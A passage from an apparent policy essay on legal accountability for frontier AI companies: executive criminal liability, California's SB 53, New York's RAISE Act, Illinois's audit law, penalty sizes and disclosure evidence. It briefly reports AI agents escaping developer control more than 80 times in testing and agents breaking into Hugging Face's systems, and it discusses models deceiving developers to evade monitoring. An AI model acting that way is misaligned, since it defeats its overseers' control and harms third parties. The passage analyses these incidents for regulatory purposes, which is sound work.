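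Lawsuits can also affect how much the public learns. California relied heavily on OpenAI's published reports, and the non-profits quoted executives who had spoken frankly about the danger. Company lawyers may therefore advise their clients to publish less. But a government that sues or investigates can demand information the company would not have volunteered. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the public learned this from the complaint. The attorney general says the company still refuses to give details of all the incidents.

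### Making executives answer personally

Florida's suit names both Altman and his company. Coffee recommended pursuing individuals as well as companies, and New England's bankers seem to have been more careful when their own money was at stake.

American food law goes further than most in holding executives personally responsible. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a large supermarket chain, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He had left sanitation to his staff, but in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his criminal conviction. Prosecutors did not have to show that he intended or took part in the violation, only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct it and that he had not done so. An executive who was powerless to act would have a defence. Park was fined only $250. In 2016, however, an appeals court upheld three-month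 jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, even though prosecutors accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

The Park case is an attractive model for AI because the offence was keeping food in dirty conditions, so prosecutors did not have to wait for anyone to fall ill. A similar law could punish the head of an AI company for letting staff test dangerous models without proper containment, even if no agent escaped. Nobody can insure against a jail sentence or pass it on to shareholders. But the doctrine applies mainly to food and drugs, so legislators would have to create a comparable offence for AI and define proper containment precisely enough for executives to know what the law required. Such a law might also drive some cautious people out of top jobs, since they would worry most about going to prison for a subordinate's mistake.

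## Disclosure, audits and penalties set by law

The laws written so far for frontier developers impose fines on companies but no prison terms on executives. They mostly require a company to publish its own safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents. California passed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble it, and both take effect on 1 January 2027.

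AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

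| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
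| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | Outside auditor; state emergency agency; attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state sets criteria for auditors | Government Operations Agency | None for developers | Criteria due by January 2028 |
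| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

### How the rules reach the people who decide

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and comply with its framework, which must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models, risks from the company's own use of its models, and internal governance. New York requires the description to be detailed. But none of the three states sets a threshold or decides how much risk is too much, so a developer that described weak tests and then carried them out would comply.

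A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore lawfully drop its pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026, if it published its justification in time. The state laws make a company's safety promises legally binding only until the company withdraws them.

California's whistleblower rules do more to inform directors of possible dangers. If a biologist at a large developer believes a model has passed a danger threshold and her manager disagrees, she can report her concern anonymously within the company, which must update her every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share her report and its response with its officers and directors, except any she accuses of wrongdoing. She can also go straight to the attorney general or a federal authority. If the company then dismisses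 her and she sues, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

This could help with a weakness of Boeing's safety committee, which relied on managers for its information. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical incidents, and it does not cover talking to journalists. Other Californian law protects employees more generally when they report lawbreaking. A report made just after a quarterly meeting might not reach directors until the model is already on sale, and they are free to disagree with it. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed copied most of these rules, but not the one about what the company must prove in court. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

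The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, security or society, so a company cannot comply merely by describing a weak approach accurately. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers can satisfy its section on responsibility by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and making particular executives responsible for managing it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and must not also run research or product development. Banks with strong risk officers have a similar arrangement.

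OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act applies to all of them, but a company that has not signed the code has to show in some other way that it complies.

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to report on whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework rules, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. In the version of the bill the Illinois Senate passed, this includes whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power to do their jobs. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

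The same text gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid the auditor from taking notes or removing copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three co-authors, describes a study of factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers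 assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and their factories reduced their pollution. Illinois could copy most of this system cheaply by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself, since it already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the law.

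California has so far chosen to prepare for AI audits, through two laws signed in September 2026, but not to require them. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state designate expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to undergo an audit.

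A developer might still want an audit to help defend itself in court. Under SB 813, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from AI but does not decide it. A clean audit would help the developer argue that it took reasonable care, while one that found faults the developer had ignored would help the victims. Companies that expect to do badly may therefore avoid audits, so a voluntary scheme will probably cover mostly the more careful developers. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the laws are a sign that audit requirements are coming.

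The White House also took a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee is a useful addition, since the state laws do not require one and Alphabet and Meta had only general risk committees. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is legally unenforceable, so directors who ignored it would break no law. But a company that falsely told investors or customers it was keeping to the accord could face a claim for deceiving them.

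### Eight minutes of revenue

The state penalties are tiny for companies of this size. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.96 billion, or $1 million every 7.8 minutes. The table compares the maximum penalties with revenue at that rate.

| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
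| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| New York's original bill, a later violation | $30 million | 4 hours |
| EU, 3% of worldwide turnover | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The EU figure assumes that Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, for a total of about $50 billion that year. The maximum EU penalty would then be about 1,500 times California's.

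In the earlier example of two competing developers, each company could gain $3.5 billion by skipping a safeguard that its rival used, so only a larger fine would deter it. California's maximum fine is 1/3,500 of that gain. The EU's maximum would be less than half of it for Anthropic. For Meta, which has revenue of nearly $200 billion, the EU's maximum would be about $6 billion, enough to deter it if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were above 58%.

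The bill that Newsom vetoed capped penalties at a percentage of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the caps as 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $2 billion of computing to train, the caps would be $200 million and $600 million. Those sums are still too little in the example, but a board would find them hard to overlook.

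SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a long series of failures might cost much more than the $1 million maximum for a single violation. Eighty violations would still cost at most $80 million, or about ten hours of Anthropic's revenue. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw it, which is a stronger measure than its fines.

### Why a small fine may still matter

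SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework. Shareholders could therefore sue directors who knowingly let managers skip a promised test to save three weeks, even if the fine for the violation is small. New York and Illinois do not let private parties sue over violations of their AI laws, but shareholders would be suing the directors under company law.

The directors could avoid this by changing the framework first, but they would then have to publish a justification that employees, journalists and attorneys general could read. A board might be embarrassed to admit that it had dropped a test for biological weapons to save time. It would probably give a more respectable reason, and if that reason was false, the company could face worse consequences than if it had skipped the test without changing the framework.

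SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. The same statement can also break securities law. Boeing agreed in 2022 to pay the SEC $200 million over misleading assurances about the safety of the 737 MAX, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million himself. Investors who relied on a false statement when they bought shares can also sue, though they would normally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless. If revealing the truth about a model cut Anthropic's value at the offering price by 5%, shareholders would lose about $55 billion, and even a small part of that would far exceed any state fine.

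Penalties for false statements work best on companies that have made specific promises. A developer that promises a particular test before every release can be penalised for skipping it, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" faces little risk. The penalties may therefore push companies towards vaguer frameworks, unless the state requires detail, as New York does.

### What publicity changed in workplaces and mines

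Disclosure could also work without any penalty, if companies care about their reputations. The best evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a set amount, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared what happened after fines just above and just below the cut-off. The violations were about equally serious, but only those above the cut-off normally led to a press release.

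After a press release, inspectors found about 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, which costs almost nothing. The study's design is convincing because an employer fined $41,000 is unlikely to differ much from one fined $39,000. Employers may have responded partly because they feared how their own workers would react to such news.

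Hans Christensen and three co-authors studied mines in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). After the explosion at Massey Energy's mine in 2010, Congress made listed companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Although the records were already on a government website, safety citations at these companies' mines fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, compared with mines whose owners did not have to report in this way. The improvement came with a fall of roughly 1% in output per worker. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings suggested that investors had started to take notice of the records.

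Emissions reporting had a similar effect. When Britain made listed companies put their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors, according to research by Downar and colleagues cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

All of these rules dealt with things people could count, such as injuries, violations or tonnes of gas. Federal law also requires inspectors to examine every underground mine at least four times a year, so a mine owner who hid a hazard had a good chance of being caught. OSHA visits most workplaces far less often, but its inspectors still had to find a violation before the agency could publicise it.

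Companies cannot count AI catastrophes that have not happened, but they can count smaller failures. Useful statistics would include how often agents got into systems without permission, how long staff took to stop them, and what share of training runs the company monitored. OpenAI gave California a figure of this kind when it disclosed that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If every large developer had to include such figures in its annual report, directors would see them before the public did, since most of the board must sign that report. Companies that looked harder for failures would also report more of them, so outsiders would need to know how each company searched.

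The state laws make little use of this evidence. Incident reports to California are exempt from its public records law, and the state's yearly summary, due from 2027, must be anonymous and aggregated. New York and Illinois have similar rules. Keeping reports secret could stop criminals from learning how to attack a developer, and may make companies more candid. But the press releases Johnson studied worked by naming the employer. A state could name the developer and the type of failure while keeping the technical details secret. Illinois's published audits come closest to this, but none is due before 2028.

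### The first year of SB 53

An early dispute showed how hard it is to enforce a rule a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the extra safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing such laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. If a company can win such a dispute by explaining what it meant, an unclear framework carries less legal risk for it than a clear one.

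The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap in SB 53, which may not require a developer to tell the state when its agents break into another company. The law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but most categories need a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack involved none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that its agents broke through barriers without deceiving anyone, or that they did so during a test. The state could answer that the test was about hacking, not about deceiving OpenAI.

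According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to the bill included limiting some incident categories to those that actually result in harm. Regulators would then receive fewer and more serious reports, but they would lose much of the warning that small accidents can provide. Airlines learn from near misses, and a regulator that wants to prevent a first catastrophe needs reports of them too.

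### Box-ticking and lobbying

Sceptics expect companies to produce the required documents and carry on as before. *Unmitigated?* gives them some support. Its researchers checked the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. None of the 100 mentioned the danger that competition would lead developers to neglect safety.

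The risks that experts rated most severe were no more likely to appear than the others. Of the 100 companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to tell which risk it addressed. This is consistent with box-ticking, though it could also be ordinary vagueness.

The study offers limited evidence about frontier developers because it sampled listed companies in December 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, and measured what companies chose to mention rather than what they did. It included only 13 developers, so one more company acknowledging misalignment would have raised the figure from 15% to 23%. Still, it suggests that companies asked to discuss "AI risks" in general will pick familiar ones, such as discrimination, which lawyers know to include because it is already illegal in many settings. Laws like SB 53 avoid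 part of this problem by naming weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

A second complaint is that the companies helped to write the rules. The main evidence is how much the bills were weakened. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protection. New York cut its penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Californian analysis does not identify who asked for California's changes. An anonymous repost of news coverage, Aggregoctt's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, says Hochul proposed weakening New York's bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. In Illinois, legislators negotiated amendments with Anthropic and others, and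 postponed the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's blog that may be unreliable.

Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the compromises, but legislators had other reasons to make them. Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill, so he may have been willing to sign only a weaker one. Legislators also need information about testing that developers have. Even if Anthropic did negotiate over the Illinois bill, the resulting law was the first in America to require independent audits of companies like Anthropic.

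According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that copies their practice requires little change from companies already following it, and more from developers with poor safety rules or none. It also slightly reduces the competitive disadvantage of restraint for careful companies, because their rivals must do some of the same work.

The state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and developers understandably want one national standard instead of three or more state ones. Congress could extend Illinois's audits to the whole country or replace all the state rules with weaker ones.
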